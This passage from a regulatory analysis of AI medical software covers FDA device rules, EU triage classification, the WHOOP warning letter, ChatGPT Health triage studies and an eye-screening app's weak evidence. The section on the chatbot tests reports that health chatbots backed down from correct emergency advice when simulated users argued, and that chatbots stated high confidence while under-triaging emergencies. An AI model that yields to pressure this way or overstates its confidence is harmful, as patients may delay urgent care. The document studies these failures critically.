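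- Manufacturers would have written their own monitoring plans, and the petition gave FDA no way to evaluate them.
- Users can't reliably notice when the software gets worse, because the true answer for a patient is often unknown until after a misdiagnosis.
- A test of whether software can find a lesion is different from a test of whether it can score a lesion that the user has pointed out, so the types are not interchangeable.

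Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the holds, arguing that if every application runs into trouble, FDA's expectations deserve a closer look. The figure doesn't settle the question, since either unclear requirements or poor testing would produce it. It does support FDA's narrower point, because these manufacturers clearly hadn't learned from one clearance how to get the next one right.

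More broadly, the company complains that American patients go without software that is routine elsewhere. It describes systems that check a scan for more than 100 findings at once, while its own nine US clearances cover 13. Reviewing findings in small groups is slow, and companies may cut findings from a product to get it cleared. FDA doesn't systematically track these cuts. But a program that looks for 100 findings has 100 chances to raise a false alarm on each scan. If each finding had a specificity of 99% and the errors were independent, about 63% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. That is a reason to test the whole product with readers, even if testing each finding separately makes no sense.

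FDA suggested a partial alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future updates in its application and can then make them without applying again. This helps with improving an existing product, but Harrison.ai says it doesn't solve the problem of getting a comprehensive product approved in the first place. FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, about five a week, so the review evidently doesn't block narrow products.

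### When decision support is not a device at all

Some software for clinicians escapes device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
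2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion excludes most of the tools in this field. Software may work with a radiologist's written report, which counts as medical information, but software that examines the scan itself is a device. FDA defines medical images broadly, including pictures taken for non-medical purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one.

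Recommending follow-up tests instead of giving a diagnosis doesn't exempt software from FDA device regulation. FDA gives two examples of software that reads a short series of heartbeat intervals from a monitor. One diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The other identifies "a possible heart rhythm irregularity" and recommends follow-up testing. FDA regulates both as devices, and it describes the second one's output as a "specific diagnostic output or directive".

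The guidance changed in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or a risk score for a particular disease. FDA now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria otherwise, it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA pairs its examples with near neighbours that it will still regulate:

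| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, such as referral to a spine surgeon | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

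Lawyers disagree about whether the change lets software with a single recommendation count as a non-device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says it does. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that such software still fails the third criterion and that FDA has only chosen not to act, a choice it can reverse. The guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger. They also point out that nobody knows where the line falls between a risk in the next 24 hours and a risk at an unspecified time in the future.

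Under these criteria, two research systems described earlier could be regulated differently if they were sold in the United States. EviOSAHS, which screens for sleep apnoea, would almost certainly count as a medical device because it analyses a photograph of the face. RareAlert calculates a risk score from a doctor's notes, so FDA might not regulate it if the doctor could review the basis for the score. It is doubtful that the doctor could, because RareAlert is a small language model trained to reproduce the combined assessments of ten others, even though it writes an explanation. RareAlert still has the better chance of avoiding review, although it misses a larger share of ill people than EviOSAHS.

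Software that only analyzes text can also be a device if it fails the fourth criterion. FDA gives the example of a program that lists follow-up options based on the latest mammography report and other records. It is a device because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the data behind the algorithm or the variables that mattered most. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device regardless of its inputs, although FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The American College of Radiology notes that online services offering to interpret scans for consumers generally fall under FDA's authority.

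### Automation bias and urgent decisions

In January, FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion, on recommendations, where it was in the 2022 guidance, to the fourth, on independent review. That seems a more natural place, since a doctor who over-relies on software is failing to review it. FDA still warns about the bias. It also still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations.

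A second version, dated 29 January, deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the section on the third criterion. The deletion has almost no practical effect, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. An urgent alert that fails the fourth is therefore a device even if it meets the third. FDA lists the January 2026 guidance as final, but like all FDA guidance, it is not legally binding.

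Cooley complains that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 conference paper published by an aerospace institute. The criticism is fair, but newer radiology experiments support FDA's concern. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. FDA writes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, whereas the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. Either effect could harm a patient with a suspected stroke.

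### Does "triage only" lower the class in Europe?

The EU has no separate device type for radiology triage. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation (2017) classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision based on it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in class I, unless the rule's provisions on monitoring the body cover it. Manufacturers can usually certify class I products themselves, but an independent body must assess products in class IIa and above.

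A tool that determines who gets examined provides information for a diagnostic decision, so calling it triage won't bring it down to class I. It may still lower the class by one step. The EU's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, includes an indicative table based on an international framework, which counts triage as guiding the next step in care:

| Patient's situation | Software that diagnoses or treats | Software that guides the next step, including triage |
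|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb |
| Serious | IIb | IIa |
| Less serious | IIa | IIa |

Triage software isn't automatically put in a lower class. DERM, which sorts urgent skin referrals, is in the highest class, according to its manufacturer. But it also names cancers and discharges patients, which is much more than triage software is allowed to do in the US.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, good-quality training data and human oversight. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs an independent assessment, as AI tools in class IIa and above do. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so describing a tool as emergency triage software adds duties instead of removing them. The EU has postponed these duties, but the Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

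Whether software is labelled triage or diagnostic may matter more in Great Britain. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives, which generally put software that allows a direct diagnosis in class IIa and much other software in class I. A manufacturer that can persuade the regulator that its product only sorts patients may therefore avoid independent assessment. The British regulator has proposed moving more software into higher classes. Until that happens, a hospital buying a class I triage tool should ask whether anyone other than the manufacturer has checked its accuracy.

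## When does a product contradict its own statement that it does not diagnose?

Even if a product never names a disease, it can still lead people to decide that they are ill or that they can safely wait. Regulators therefore consider more than the disclaimer when they determine a product's intended use.

### Claims and design count as well as the disclaimer

Under FDA's rules, a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people responsible for its labelling. FDA can infer that intent from the product's claims and design, and from how they distribute it. The MHRA, the British device regulator, similarly says in its guidance on software that a general disclaimer such as "this product is not a medical device" is not acceptable if the labelling or advertising makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

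In 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, took action against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, and the app rated its risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could do this. The companies that settled agreed not to claim that an app detects melanoma unless they have scientific evidence. The FTC didn't need to decide whether the apps were medical devices, because an unsupported health claim is deceptive advertising either way.

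One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented, arguing that the FTC should not demand very stringent evidence from health apps if developers adequately explain the apps' limitations. Her argument is reasonable for a step counter but less convincing for a mole app, because a general warning about accuracy doesn't tell users which "low risk" results are wrong.

### WHOOP and the blood pressure estimate

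WHOOP sells a fitness wristband with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The user calibrates it once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. Each morning, it then estimates systolic and diastolic blood pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, and displays both numbers.

FDA met WHOOP twice in May 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 14 July, which SGB Media reprints in full. FDA wrote that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so WHOOP's blood pressure feature was a medical device that the company was selling without authorization. FDA pointed to a green, yellow and orange gauge and to the promise of "medical-grade" insights on a web page. It had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" the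 design, and noted that some people were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure anyway.

FDA's best argument is that the product could give false reassurance. Suppose a man with hypertension gets falsely low blood pressure estimates every morning. When his doctor measures a high value, they may both blame nerves, and his hypertension may go untreated. Hypertension often causes no symptoms, so he may have no other warning before it damages his heart or kidneys.

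WHOOP replied that the feature helps people understand how their bodies respond to daily life and does not diagnose or treat anything. It relied on a law that exempts software that is for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease, and kept selling the feature.

Karow, a consultant to device makers, makes the best argument for the company's side in the commentary *WHOOP, There It Is*. Karow argues that if any product whose measurements can help diagnose a disease is a medical device, then bathroom scales are too, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity, and the exemption would cover almost nothing. Karow also objects that other fitness trackers use traffic-light colours, and that FDA gave no details about how many people were monitoring their hypertension.

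The comparison with scales shows that FDA's argument was too broad, but it doesn't answer the point about harm, since a faulty scale rarely leads anyone to go without treatment for a dangerous disease. Karow also criticizes WHOOP. She thinks the phrase "medical-grade" decided the matter against the company, and notes that it sold the estimate in its top subscription tier, together with features that FDA had cleared as medical.

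FDA then changed its policy. New guidance on wellness products, dated 6 January 2026, allows wristbands to estimate blood pressure with optical sensors as long as the company makes no medical claims about the result. By late June, FDA had closed the case. FDA wrote in its letter that, given the company's changes and the new guidance, it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the modified feature.

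WHOOP's chief executive called this a major development, which it is for the company. But FDA did not say that the warning had been wrong. Its letter covers only the modified feature and doesn't list the modifications. In January, Karow found only one change, the removal of the words "medical" and "clinical grade", though WHOOP may have made others before June.

### A wellness notice or a diagnostic claim?

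Karow thinks the new distinction is between collecting data about users and interpreting it for them. The guidance also allows a wellness product to suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the usual range, if the notice names no disease and does not call the reading abnormal. "Your readings have been higher than usual, and you may want to talk to a doctor" is probably a wellness notice, while "Your readings suggest hypertension" is a diagnostic claim.

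The permitted notice closely resembles a referral-first output, but a wellness company, unlike the maker of a referral-first tool, doesn't have to show the FDA how many ill people its notice misses.

Under this rule, whether a product needs FDA review depends more on the words a company chooses than on what its customers learn. In September 2025, Apple obtained FDA clearance for a feature that notifies people of possible hypertension but doesn't show a blood pressure reading. WHOOP can avoid the same review because it shows the reading without mentioning hypertension. A WHOOP user who sees 150 over 95 can find out what that means in a few seconds, and will then know more than the Apple user.

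Some of the original dispute is still open. The guidance doesn't settle whether coloured gauges count as interpretation, according to Karow, and it gives developers little help with designing alerts.

### ChatGPT Health and the choice to wait

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But it also says the product can help with how urgently to encourage people to see a clinician, which is triage.

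In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot a few days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

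Half of the 60 cases had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Headlines used this figure, but it comes from four cases covering only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma response, the chatbot identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then reasoned that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

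The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Including these, 33 of its 192 emergency responses, or 17%, under-triaged the patient. Neither percentage estimates how often real users get bad advice, because the researchers chose the illnesses. The results do suggest that the chatbot misjudges how long a patient can wait. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster OPB for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that it struggled when there was an "element of time".

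ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when users mention suicidal thoughts, but this safeguard was also unreliable. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 test cases, and less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for those who had not. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none when normal blood test results were added.

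### Is the problem the chatbot or the test?

OpenAI objected to the study's method, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of [the chatbot's] performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it built the chatbot for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the product has reached millions.

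Independent researchers have made the methodological criticism in more detail. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the original prompt told the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six other leading models and varied the format. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers rated as less urgent than "go now" changed a great deal:

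| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Letter | 21% |

Natural questions and free-text answers gave the worst results here, although OpenAI's objection implies they should give better ones. But all the free-text "errors" were advice to see a doctor soon, usually the same day, and many came with conditions. For suspected ketoacidosis, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or the patient couldn't check them. This advice was scored simply as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample rated such answers as safe.

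The same physician did not think that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department. Three physicians on the original team had consulted guidelines and agreed that he did. If experts disagree about the case behind most of the errors, 51.6% is a weak estimate. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that its advice was safe. They also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

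A longer conversation could help, because the chatbot can ask whether the inhaler worked, but it also gives the user a chance to argue. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated users. The bots correctly recognised emergencies but then backed down, which the developers fixed before releasing the revised safety measures. In the ChatGPT Health study, comments from friends or family changed the advice in some borderline cases, and about half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

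No independent retest of ChatGPT Health seems to have been published, although Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the original team plans to test updated versions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* claims that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, and that the rate of health answers flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a factually correct answer can still advise someone to wait too long for care.

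A test of the ordinary chatbot is more informative because it covers breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5's results look much better than the asthma results, but the two tests used different cases, products and scoring.

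### How advice to wait does harm without a diagnosis

A person with ketoacidosis who waits two days to get care may die because of the delay, whether or not the chatbot named the disease. Many people also ask when advice can still change what they do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

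Whether such a tool does harm on balance depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people with an emergency consult a chatbot, when 700 were about to go to hospital and 300 were going to wait. The chatbot wrongly tells 10% of each group to wait and the rest to go, and half of the people whose plans it contradicts follow its advice. It then delays care for 35 people who would have gone to hospital and sends 135 who would have stayed at home, so 100 more people go overall.

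If it wrongly tells 50% to wait, 175 people stay at home because of it and only 75 go, so 100 fewer people get emergency care. With m for the share of emergencies the chatbot misses, w for the share of people who would have waited anyway, and f for the share who follow advice that contradicts their plans, it does more harm than good when

(1 − w) × m × f > w × (1 − m) × f

which simplifies to m > w. In the example, the chatbot becomes harmful on balance when it misses more than 30% of emergencies. This ignores the cost of sending healthy people to hospital and assumes that people follow reassuring and alarming advice equally often.

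A disclaimer can only affect f, the likelihood that people follow the chatbot's advice, and f cancels out. If "this is not medical advice" makes people less likely to follow any of the advice, it prevents some of the 35 delays but also some of the 135 useful hospital visits. It would improve the balance only if it made people more sceptical of reassurance than of alarm.

A plausible guess for f is one half. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of the people whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. The reviewed studies reported no serious harm from the tools' advice.

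### SKINOPATHY AI's safeguards and its evidence

The smartphone eye-screening app *SKINOPATHY AI* reflects more thought about disclaimers than most. Besides the non-diagnostic labels and cautious advice described earlier, it stores no diagnoses, warns users about some poor recordings and has a consent form that explains the app's limits. Its developers publish the formulas behind every score, so outsiders can check them.

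The evidence is at a much earlier stage. The developers have run small pilots and say that full clinical validation is still under way:

| What the app measures | Pilot sample | Size of the planned study |
|---|---|---|
| Redness | 40 photographs | 200 |
| Blink rate, for dry eye | 30 videos | 150 |
| Pupil reflex | 20 recordings | 100 |
| Yellowing, for jaundice | 30 photographs | 200 |
| Paleness, for anaemia | 20 people | 100 |
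| Growths at the edge of the cornea | 25 photographs | 150 |

The app missed the growth in 4 of the 25 photographs (16%), and with so few photographs the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 36%. Someone whose growth is missed can see the same "no lesion detected" message as someone with a healthy eye, so cautious wording for positive results does not help them.

In the developers' example, the app labels a redness score of 3.66 out of 10 "mild, monitor", and it recommends an evaluation for scores above 4.0. Scores from two phones photographing the same eyes differed by 0.7 points on average, so the app could tell a user to monitor the redness or to get an evaluation depending on the phone. Redness alone is also a poor guide to urgency, since a slightly red eye with pain or blurred vision can be an emergency.

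The blink test has a simpler problem, which is that it counts blinks for only ten seconds and multiplies by six. One blink gives a rate of 6 a minute, two give 12, and four give 24. The app treats fewer than 8 a minute as a high risk of dry eye, 12 to 20 as normal and more than 20 as elevated. A person who blinks 15 times a minute, at random intervals, has about a 29% chance of blinking no more than once in ten seconds, which the app would rate as high risk, and a 24% chance of blinking four or more times, which it would rate as elevated. The app would therefore misclassify this healthy person about half the time, even if it counted every blink correctly. Real blinking may be more regular, but the developers use the same random model for their margin of error.

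The pupil test may not measure the pupil. The published formula divides the width of the iris, the coloured ring, by the width of the eye. Bright light shrinks the pupil but does not move the outer edge of the iris, so the pupil's reaction would not change this ratio. The developers nevertheless report that 17 of 20 recordings showed the expected reaction. Either the software does something the formula omits or it detects another movement, such as squinting. The developers suggest adding the test to concussion assessment, where a falsely normal result could be dangerous.

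The developers say the app issues no clinical interpretations. But "high dry-eye risk" and "seek prompt ophthalmic care" are clinical interpretations, and users will reasonably treat them as such.

### What each product says and what its users do

| Product | What the company says | What the user sees | What the user may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp and Mole Detective | The app can assess melanoma risk | Low, medium or high risk | See a doctor, or leave the mole alone |
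| WHOOP | A wellness feature that does not diagnose | Two blood pressure numbers | Stop worrying, or measure again with a cuff |
| ChatGPT Health | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Advice on how soon to get care | Go to hospital, book an appointment or wait |
| SKINOPATHY AI | For screening only, not diagnostic | Scores with labels such as "normal" and "monitor" | See an eye specialist, or do nothing |

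With each of these products, a user can get a result that leads them to do nothing, and no clinician will know. The doctor using DermaSensor can at least look at the mole again. WHOOP's users have a partial safeguard because they needed a cuff to set up the feature. They may be able to check a worrying number, but they have little reason to check a reassuring one.

ChatGPT Health and SKINOPATHY AI contradict their statements that they do not diagnose most clearly, because both tell people how soon to seek care. WHOOP is harder to judge because its numbers don't include advice. A healthy athlete may use them only to plan training, but a person with hypertension will probably read them as a medical result.

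### Do people notice disclaimers?

There is little direct evidence on whether disclaimers work for medical AI, but American dietary supplements are a close comparison. When their labels make certain health claims, they must also say that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research on these labels in 2015 and concluded that the disclaimers don't reliably convey this to consumers. FDA's remark that WHOOP users were monitoring their hypertension is consistent with that conclusion, although it is only an anecdote. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people were willing to act on medical advice from AI regardless of its quality.

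Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of chatbot models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. The decline may matter less if people were ignoring the disclaimers, but it removes a reminder that the chatbot has not examined them.

A chatbot's stated confidence identifies wrong answers no better than a general warning does. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of the available ratings, including all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

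Specific warnings are more useful than general ones. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high or you can't check them" tells a patient with diabetes when to stop following the advice to wait. Most of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected included a condition like this. The ketone warning still works only if the patient owns a meter, understands the reading and is well enough to act on it.
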